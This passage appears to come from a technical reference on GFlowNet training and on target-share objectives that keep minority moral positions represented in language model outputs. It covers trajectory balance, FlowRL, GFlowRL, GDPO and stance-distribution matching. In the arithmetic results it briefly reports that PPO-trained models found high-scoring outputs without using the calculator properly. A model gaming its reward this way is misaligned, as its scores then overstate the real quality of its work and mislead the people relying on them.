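$$\pi(y) = \frac{F(s_1)}{Z} \times \frac{F(s_2)}{F(s_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{R(y)}{F(s_{n-1})} = \frac{R(y)}{Z}$$

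### The trajectory balance loss

No one can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the model has to learn the right probabilities from samples. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a loss that checks a whole text at once:

$$L_{\text{TB}}(x,y) = \left(\log \frac{Z(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{R(x,y)}\right)^2$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a finished answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the product of the answer's token probabilities, and $R(x,y)$ its reward, which must be positive. $Z(x)$ is an estimate of the total reward of all answers to the prompt, usually learned alongside the model. The loss is zero for every answer only when $\pi = R/Z$. (The general formula has another factor for objects such as molecules, which a program can build in several orders. A text written from left to right has only one.)

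If two answers have rewards of 4 and 1, $Z$ should be 5. A model that gives the second answer a probability of 5% has a loss of $(\log 0.25)^2$, or about 1.9, on that answer, and training raises the probability toward 20%, where the loss is zero.

Earlier losses compared neighbouring steps, so a high reward took many updates to affect the probabilities of the first tokens. Trajectory balance uses the reward to adjust all the tokens' probabilities at once, but its updates can be noisier.

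### The same target as the KL penalty

To keep the text sensible, developers usually include a reference model in the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The model then samples in proportion to this product rather than to the score $r$ itself. This target is the optimum of training with a KL penalty, so it protects a minority view no more than that training does.

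The two methods differ in how training approaches this target, but this difference mostly disappears when the model trains on its own fresh samples. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) shows that the average update then points in the same direction as an update that reduces the KL divergence from the target. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives a similar squared loss from the KL penalty.

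The squared loss is more useful when the training texts come from a source other than the model. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) note in *f-Trajectory Balance* that its minimum stays the same with such texts. A developer could therefore train on human arguments against eating meat that the model hardly ever writes. The human texts would keep the view in the training data, and the reward would determine how often the model expresses it.

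Without such texts, the model's probability of expressing a rare view can stay wrong for a long time, because training corrects only the probabilities of answers it samples. If a model expresses a position in 1% of its answers and writes eight answers per prompt, the position is missing from 92% of the groups of eight. Dall'Antonia and colleagues propose giving extra weight to sampled answers that the model writes too rarely. This speeds up learning on standard GFlowNet benchmarks, but an answer must still be sampled to receive the extra weight.

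If the reward includes a reference model, and each round of self-training uses the latest model as that reference, selection compounds as it does under an ordinary KL penalty. A reward without a reference model gives the same target in every round, but only the scoring model then keeps the text readable.

### From random numbers to stories

Hu, Jain and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023). In their simplest test, they prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from a uniform distribution. Training with PPO made it produce valid numbers but left the distribution skewed. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to about 0.0001. The reward was the desired probability of each number,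 with no reference model to preserve the original skew.

The other tasks were continuing a text, filling in a missing sentence in a story, deciding whether a film review was subjective, and arithmetic. Hu and colleagues measured diversity only for the continuations, by embedding distance. Their model's sentences were more varied than those from diverse beam search, a method that looks for several likely continuations. But they designed the reward to favour sentences to which the original model gave a high probability. At the setting used for their printed examples, a view with a 5% share would fall to about 3.3% if each view were a single text.

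The arithmetic results suggest that matching the whole reward distribution also makes a model less likely to rely entirely on one error in the scoring. On problems longer than those in training, the GFlowNet model answered 40.7% correctly, compared with 12.8% after SFT and 5.6% after PPO. PPO had found outputs that scored well but did not use the calculator properly. Similarly, if a judge slightly undervalues a moral position, the position would become rarer without vanishing, provided that the reward is not too sharply peaked.

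### Preference data

In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) applied the idea to pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Their loss penalises imbalance between neighbouring tokens, and the reward comes from the reference model and the recorded preferences, with no separate reward model. They trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on conversations with an assistant and on summaries of forum posts. The table shows results for the conversations. Diversity is the average embedding distance between answers, multiplied by 100, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one in the dataset.

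| Training | Diversity | Win rate (± standard error) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.6 | – | 75 |
| DPO | 35.3 | 51.8% ± 1.9 | 176 |
| DPO, temperature 1.5 | 50.8 | 20.6% ± 13.2 | – |
| GDPO | 69.0 | 43.7% ± 9.0 | 69 |

GDPO's outputs were nearly twice as diverse as DPO's, and raising DPO's temperature did not close the gap. Their win rates differed by no more than the margin of error. On summaries, where there is less reason for outputs to vary, GDPO did worse than several other methods.

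Kwon and colleagues hoped that more varied answers would represent more groups of people, but they did not test this. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. GDPO's three answers decline to give medical advice, ask for more detail and offer information about long-term consequences. The answers differ in approach but don't express different views on whether heavy drinking is wrong. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a biased reward can still produce biased answers.

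### Reasoning models

Later work applied this approach to mathematics and programming. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using a small additional network to estimate $Z(x)$. The larger model averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, a common method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. FlowRL's solutions to competition problems scored nearly twice as high for diversity as PPO's when rated by GPT-4o-mini.

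In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that FlowRL's network for $Z(x)$ did more harm than good. Replacing the network's output with random noise left accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks about the same (36.2% against 35.6%). FlowRL's gradients (the signals that update the model) exceeded a million in 55 of 421 training steps, while GRPO's averaged 0.24. GFlowRL instead estimates $\log Z(x)$ by averaging over the answers already sampled for each prompt. This method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 40.9% and also worked on a 235-billion-parameter model, where FlowRL failed.

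A language model rated the variety of solution methods from 1 to 5. GFlowRL scored 3.93, FlowRL 2.64, GRPO 1.21 and PPO 1.15. These scores show that the solutions differed, but not whether each kind appeared in proportion to its reward. Random noise worked in FlowRL, so it is doubtful that accurate matching explains the gains.

Mathematics is also an easy case for diversity because all correct solutions to a problem get the same reward, so at the optimum the model produces them in the same relative proportions as the reference model. Moral answers usually get unequal scores, and two of FlowRL's adjustments would magnify the differences.

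One adjustment rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of one. If four of eight answers defend eating meat and score 0.01 higher than the four that condemn it, the rescaled rewards are +1 for the first four and −1 for the others. FlowRL's setting corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.067$. If the reference model is evenly split between the two views, the target odds in favour of the first are therefore $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion to one.

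The other adjustment divides log-probabilities by answer length to prevent very large updates. If all answers have $n$ tokens, setting the loss to zero gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a length of 100 tokens has the same effect as making $\beta$ a hundred times smaller. Liu and colleagues, who also divide by length, call the effect mild when answers have similar lengths. But similar lengths only remove the bias between long and short answers, and the target remains much sharper. (Both calculations were made for this reference. Real training may stop long before it reaches these targets.)

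Li, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Mode Collapse*, 2026) object that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL, which can concentrate a model on a few answers. They instead calculate the ideal share for each answer in a sampled group and train the model towards those shares. On text-based optimisation puzzles, average solution quality was 43.9% with this method, compared with 40.1% under GRPO. But the method cannot help a view that none of the sampled answers express.

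*GFlowPO* (2026) lists other uses of GFlowNets with language models, including puzzles, safety testing and prompts for image generators, but none of them concerns moral views.

### How the number of phrasings affects a view's share

A GFlowNet assigns probability to texts, so a view's share is the summed reward of all the texts that express it:

$$P(\text{view}) = \frac{\sum_{y \text{ expresses the view}} R(y)}{\sum_{y} R(y)}$$

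Suppose a model can write 90 texts that defend eating meat and 10 that condemn it. If every text has the same reward, the model will defend eating meat nine times as often as it condemns it, even though the scoring model rates both views equally. The table shows how other rewards change the result.

| Reward | Defends eating meat (90 phrasings) | Condemns it (10 phrasings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every text | 90% | 10% |
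| 1 for texts that defend it, 0.01 for texts that condemn it | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Equal scores, multiplied by the probabilities of an evenly split reference model | 50% | 50% |
| A total of 80 for the first view and 20 for the second, divided among their texts | 80% | 20% |

In the second row, sampling in proportion to reward offers little protection, because a view that the scoring model rates near zero is still almost never sampled. In the third row, each view is weighted by its share in the reference model instead of by its number of phrasings, so any skew in that model remains.

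Bengio and colleagues faced the same counting problem with molecules. If a program can build one molecule in $n$ orders and treats each order as a separate object, the molecule appears $n$ times too often. They solved this by making all $n$ orders lead to the same endpoint. In a language model, each text is its own endpoint, so the method counts "Eating meat is wrong" and "People should not eat animals" separately even though they express the same view.

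### Rewarding views instead of texts

To protect moral positions, a developer would need to group answers by view and give each view a reward that reflects legitimate disagreement. A classifier can label the answers in a sample, since counting every possible phrasing is impossible. The developer could then divide each view's reward by that view's share of the sample, following the rule from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*.

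Suppose that defending meat-eating has a reward of 0.8 and condemning it 0.2, and that nine of ten sampled answers defend it. The adjusted rewards are 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, for each defence and 0.2/0.1, or 2, for the condemnation, so training makes condemnation more common. When eight of ten answers defend it, both adjusted rewards are 1 and training no longer favours either answer.

The paper tested the rule on a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one region, while the new rule covered all of them and reduced the distance from the target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The grid has known outcomes, whereas a moral classifier can mislabel answers. A view that never appears in the sample also still gets no reward.

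Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that GFlowNet fine-tuning can be overly sensitive to how sharply peaked the reward is. This may be because the loss is squared. The score gap of 1.39 from an 80 to 20 preference becomes a gap of 13.9 in the log reward at $\beta = 0.1$ and 139 at $\beta = 0.01$, so a few badly matched answers can dominate an update. Liu and colleagues limit the influence of such answers, and without this limit their average mathematics score fell from 40.9% to 37.0%.

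Representing moral views proportionally requires a much flatter reward, but with a flat reward, bad answers would also be sampled more often. A developer would therefore have to score quality and moral position separately, with a reward that varies sharply with quality and only slightly with position.

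## Training toward a target share for each position

A developer who has decided how often each position should appear can write those shares into the training objective. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching as a way to do this. Their experiments on one-sided training, introduced earlier, show what a model can lose without it. A target share directly protects only a model's defaults, not its steerability.

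### What one-sided training removes

The experiment used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and checked by research students. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, one question offers a choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open, which reflect different attitudes toward uncertainty. Other dimensions contrast individual choice with duty to a group, or deference to authority with an equal say. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each pole, making twelve copies of each model. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

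To test steerability, they described one pole in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction for both poles. They also tested recognition by asking the model which of the two answers matched a described pole. The table gives Llama-3.1's averages on the test questions.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT toward one pole | After recognition training |
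|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer matches the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The first figure is 50% because copies trained in opposite directions cancel out any initial lean.)

Steering mostly failed on questions where recognition had failed too, and further training on recognition alone restored both. This suggests that steering depends on recognition, but the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. A second experiment used political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. SFT toward one group's views lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition is unlikely to explain the fall in steerability. Recognition training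 still raised steerability to 66%.

The multiple-choice scores also exaggerate how much the models lost. When Llama-3.1 answered in its own words, a judge rated how well it followed instructions to take the untrained side, with 4 meaning balanced and 7 meaning full compliance. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models still leaned toward the side they were told to take. The training questions were all multiple-choice, which may have taught the models a habit specific to that format.

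A stronger KL penalty preserved steerability better than it preserved the model's default answers. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, nearly all default answers moved to the trained pole at every penalty strength. Steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 2$ but fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$.

Disagreement in the training data offered little protection. When all the preference labels favoured one pole, RLHF with $\beta = 0.001$ moved 92% of Llama-3.1's default answers to it. When a random quarter of the labels favoured the other pole, the figure was 93%, because the reward model had learned to score the majority's pole higher on nearly every question. With 45% of labels favouring the other pole, it was still 70%. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

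### Adding a target to the objective

Let $p_\pi(s)$ be the share of a model's answers that express position $s$, and $q(s)$ the share the developer wants. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

A larger $\kappa$ means a stronger pull toward the target. (The paper writes both coefficients as inverses.)

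Let $\pi_R$ be the optimum without the target and $p_R$ its shares of positions. Any other model's distance from $\pi_R$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_R) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_R) + \sum_s p_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_R(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The first part compares the shares of positions, and the second compares the answers within each position. The target concerns only the shares, so changing the answers within a position would lower the original objective without bringing the shares closer to the target. The new optimum therefore changes how often each position appears but not the mix of answers within it. Suppose 1% of the original optimum's answers condemn eating meat, 0.6% because of animal suffering and 0.4% because of the climate. If the target raises the position to 6%, the two arguments rise to 3.6% and 2.4%.

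The new shares are a weighted geometric average of the reward optimum and the target:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

Suppose the reward optimum favours one position by 99 to 1, the target is 70 to 30, and $\beta = \kappa$. The resulting odds are $\sqrt{99 \times 70/30} \approx 15.2$, or shares of about 94% and 6%. An ordinary average of the two distributions would have given the minority 15.5%. Raising the minority share from 6% to 25% would require $\kappa$ to be about 14 times as large as $\beta$.

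Entropy bonuses and GFlowNets can favour a position merely because a model has more ways to phrase it. Training toward a target share avoids this problem, because splitting one answer into many paraphrases does not change the position's share if each paraphrase earns the same reward as the original and their probabilities add up to the original's.

### Why a protected position can still become very rare

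Under ordinary RLHF, a position with a lower reward vanishes as $\beta$ approaches zero. With the target penalty at a fixed strength, its share instead approaches

$$\frac{q(s)\,e^{M_s/\kappa}}{\sum_t q(t)\,e^{M_t/\kappa}}$$

where $M_s$ is the highest reward of any answer expressing position $s$. This is positive whenever $q(s)$ is positive. But the exponential can make it tiny if $\kappa$ is small compared with the difference in reward.

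The table, calculated for this report, applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which annotators prefer one view by 80 to 20 and the reference model is split evenly between the two views. The target share for the minority view is 30%.

| Strength of target | Minority view, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 20% | 1 in a million | practically 0 | 0 |
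| κ = 0.1 | 21% | 0.06% | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| κ = 1 | 25% | 12% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| κ = 10 | 29% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

A developer could instead allow any shares within a set KL distance of the target, but a position could still disappear. Removing one with a 5% target share produces a distance of only about 0.05, so a limit of 0.06 would allow it.

As $\beta$ falls, only the highest-scoring answers within each position remain, so the reasons given for a position can narrow even while its share holds steady. The same can happen under repeated curation.

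### Stance-distribution matching in practice

No developer can calculate the exact shares, so Dierking and colleagues estimate them from samples. In each training step, the model writes eight answers to each of eight prompts. One judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, decides which prompts are relevant to the dimension with the target. The same model then places each answer to those prompts on a seven-point scale between the poles. A running count of roughly the last 256 usable answers gives the current share $\hat p(s)$ of each point on the scale, and an answer at point $s$ receives the extra reward

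$$\kappa\,\big[\log q(s) - \log \hat p(s)\big]$$

With $\kappa = 1$, a stance that has a target of 30% but makes up only 1% of recent answers receives a bonus of about 3.4. A stance that has a target of 70% but makes up 99% of recent answers receives a penalty of about 0.35.

The count pools answers from all relevant prompts, so a model could meet a 50-50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural for a broad value dimension, since users ask many different questions. For particular moral positions, pooling is a serious weakness, because a model that always defended eating meat and always condemned euthanasia could look balanced.

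The evaluation is preliminary, covering two settings and one base model, Llama3-8B-SFT. In both settings, a reward model favoured one end of one dimension, and the target applied to a different dimension.

| Rewarded pole | Default answers at that pole, first checkpoint to last | Dimension with the target | KL distance from target, base model to final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive achievement | 43% to 97% | Deference to authority | 0.58 to 0.24 |
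| Indulgence | 82% to 91% | Individualism | 1.12 to 0.67 |

The stances moved toward their targets, and the reward still took effect. In the second setting, the two aims partly conflicted because many questions about individualism also concern indulgence. Dierking and colleagues compared the final models with the base model but not with a model trained on the reward alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the target. They also used the same judge for training and evaluation, and they left open whether the method preserves steerability.

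Both targets divided the answers equally between the two sides, so the experiment did not test a rare position. The settings would have to change to handle one, because the method avoids zeros by adding half an answer to the count for each of the seven points, which keeps every estimated share above about 0.2%. By this report's calculation, a position with a 0.1% target would receive almost no bonus even after it had disappeared.

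The targets also gave no weight to the middle of the scale, so training discouraged balanced answers, including any that set out both sides fairly. A developer who wants each user to see several positions would need a different target.

### Learning the shares from preference data

The developer chose the target in these runs. Other methods infer the target shares from people's judgements. Preference matching, for example, uses a reward model's probabilities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers try to match a model's outputs to a distribution of human values, although many measure the mismatch.

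Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, infer shares from comparisons between pairs of answers, without knowing who made each comparison. Their aim, population-proportional alignment, is for each answer to appear about as often as people rank it first. They find each answer's worst result against any rival:

$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \text{ preferred to } y_j)$$

Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so the share of such people cannot exceed $u_i$. The model then gives each answer a probability proportional to $u_i$.

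With two answers this is exact, and an 80 to 20 split stays 80 to 20. Suppose instead that there are three views on eating meat, with these invented rankings:

- 60% rank "fine" first, then "fine if the animals lived well", then "wrong".
- 30% rank "fine if the animals lived well" first and divide evenly over which of the others comes second.
- 10% rank "wrong" first and "fine" last.

The values of $u_i$ are 60%, 40% and 10%, which add to 110%. Dividing each by this total gives 55%, 36% and 9%. The compromise gains a little because many people rank it second, but each view keeps at least 91% of its proper share. A model that simply maximised a reward fitted to the same comparisons would always answer "fine".

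Pairwise comparisons can fail to show what share of people puts each view first. Suppose half of one population ranks three views A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while half of a second population ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations, yet nobody in the first puts B first and half the people in the second do. Asking people for their first choice would reveal the difference.

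Proportionality also lowers average approval. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group a share and also always select an answer that beats each rival by majority vote. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on invented preferences among ten colours. Their method's answers beat the original model's in 62% of comparisons, and DPO's did so in 86%. They measured proportionality by dividing the worst-served group's share of answers by its share of people, so a fully proportional model would score 1. Their method scored 0.09 and DPO scored zero.

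Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn several reward models with different weights instead of just one. For any two answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher should match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. A developer can then train a language model on each reward model and pick among these language models at random, according to the weights. If reward models with 80% of the weight score defences of meat-eating higher and the other 20% score condemnations higher, users would see roughly those shares of each view, even if each language model only ever gave one side.

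On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the annotators' split better than the best possible model that always picks the majority's preference. That baseline is easy to beat because it treats every disagreement as unanimous. Halpern and colleagues used the rewards only to rank sampled answers and did not fine-tune language models on them.

In *No Preference Left Behind*, the model first writes a marker for an opinion, such as "very bad job", and then an answer that should express it. Training moves the share of each marker toward a target, which may come from survey counts or from a human decision about fairness. In a test on US survey opinions with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the distance from the target was 0.07, compared with 0.12 after SFT and 0.35 after DPO (zero is a perfect match). However, GPT-4o found the marked opinion in only 58% of the answers, so accurate marker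 shares did not ensure accurate shares in the text.

### Population shares, equal shares or reasonable views

These methods still do not determine which shares are right. The table shows three possible sets of target shares for a question with four positions, using invented levels of support.

| Position | Population shares | Equal shares | Reasonable views only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is fine | 75% | 25% | 76% |
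| Fine only if the animals lived well | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong | 4% | 25% | 4% |
| Animal suffering never matters | 1% | 25% | 0% |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a target based on population shares, where a model should express an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of the population holds it. The developer can check the result against surveys, and no official has to judge which views have merit. But popularity does not make a moral view correct. The target also depends on which population the developer chooses, since a view with 4% support in one country may have 40% in another.

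People who want advice may also object to getting a randomly drawn answer. Kim and colleagues note that exact proportionality is a voting rule called random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person's first choice decides the outcome. Someone who asked twice about a dying parent's wish for euthanasia could get opposite recommendations. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population when an issue is highly contested.

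Small samples of human judgements are poor training targets for rare views. For example, the dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected have only about 32 judgements each, so a position with 5% support can easily be missing from the sample. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the human distribution is itself an estimate, and add that a concentrated distribution can be appropriate where people strongly agree.

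**Equal shares** give rare positions the most protection and need no survey, but they create false balance on questions where nearly everyone agrees. They also depend on how the positions are divided. If the only positions on eating meat are "fine" and "wrong", each gets half. If "wrong because of suffering" and "wrong because of the climate" count separately, condemnation gets two thirds, even though no one's opinion has changed.

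**Reasonable views only.** This target keeps a model from promoting cruelty merely because some people support it. It still needs a rule for dividing shares among the remaining views. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable, and a panel in 1850 might well have excluded the view that women should vote.

An automatic test of reasonableness would be risky too. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while still matching the annotators fairly well. Suppose 5% of people take the opposite side from everyone else on every question. A reward model for this group would disagree with a random person 95% of the time, compared with 5% for the majority's model, so it could be removed as an outlier. The overall match would stay good because the group is small.

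### Who might set the target

In stance-distribution matching, the developer sets the target shares. This is simple, but it gives a company direct control over how often millions of users see each moral view. Methods that learn from comparisons leave that decision to the people who supply the comparisons, often a small group of contractors.

A panel chosen by lot would have a better claim to speak for the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) gives more weight to feedback from under-represented groups, so that the weighted feedback resembles that of a demographically representative panel. But demographic balance does not guarantee a wide range of moral views. A random panel of 100 may well include nobody who holds a view with 1% support.

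Estimating target shares with a language model is cheaper than surveying people. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a language model answer from different perspectives, then combines the results to predict a population's opinions from its demographic make-up. This could supply targets for questions that no survey has asked, but any stereotypes in the model would become part of the target.

A developer could combine these sources, for example by using surveys to set the shares and a public panel to decide which positions deserve a minimum share. Web text is a poor substitute for either, because a target based on it would underrepresent the views of people who write little online.

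### Targets over repeated rounds

Dierking, Kim and Halpern and their colleagues did not run their methods over repeated rounds of self-training, and neither did *No Preference Left Behind*. But the formulas imply that if each round used the latest model as the reference, while the target and the reward stayed fixed, repeated rounds would lead to the same shares as letting $\beta$ approach zero in a single round.

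In the 80 to 20 example with $\beta = \kappa = 1$ and a 30% target, the minority view's share would be 25% after one round and 12% after three, and would settle at 9.7%. Without the target, it would be 1.5% after three rounds. This calculation, made for this reference, assumes perfect training and an accurate judge.

In practice, as with GFlowNets, the bonus applies only to positions that the model still writes. If a view has nearly vanished, the model would need human texts expressing it before the bonus could work. The target could then keep the view's share from falling again.

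The prediction also requires a fixed target. If model judges supply new comparisons in every round and the developer re-estimates the shares from them, any bias in the judges changes the target as well as the model. Human judgements collected once and kept outside the training loop would prevent that, though the developer would have to update them as people's moral views change.
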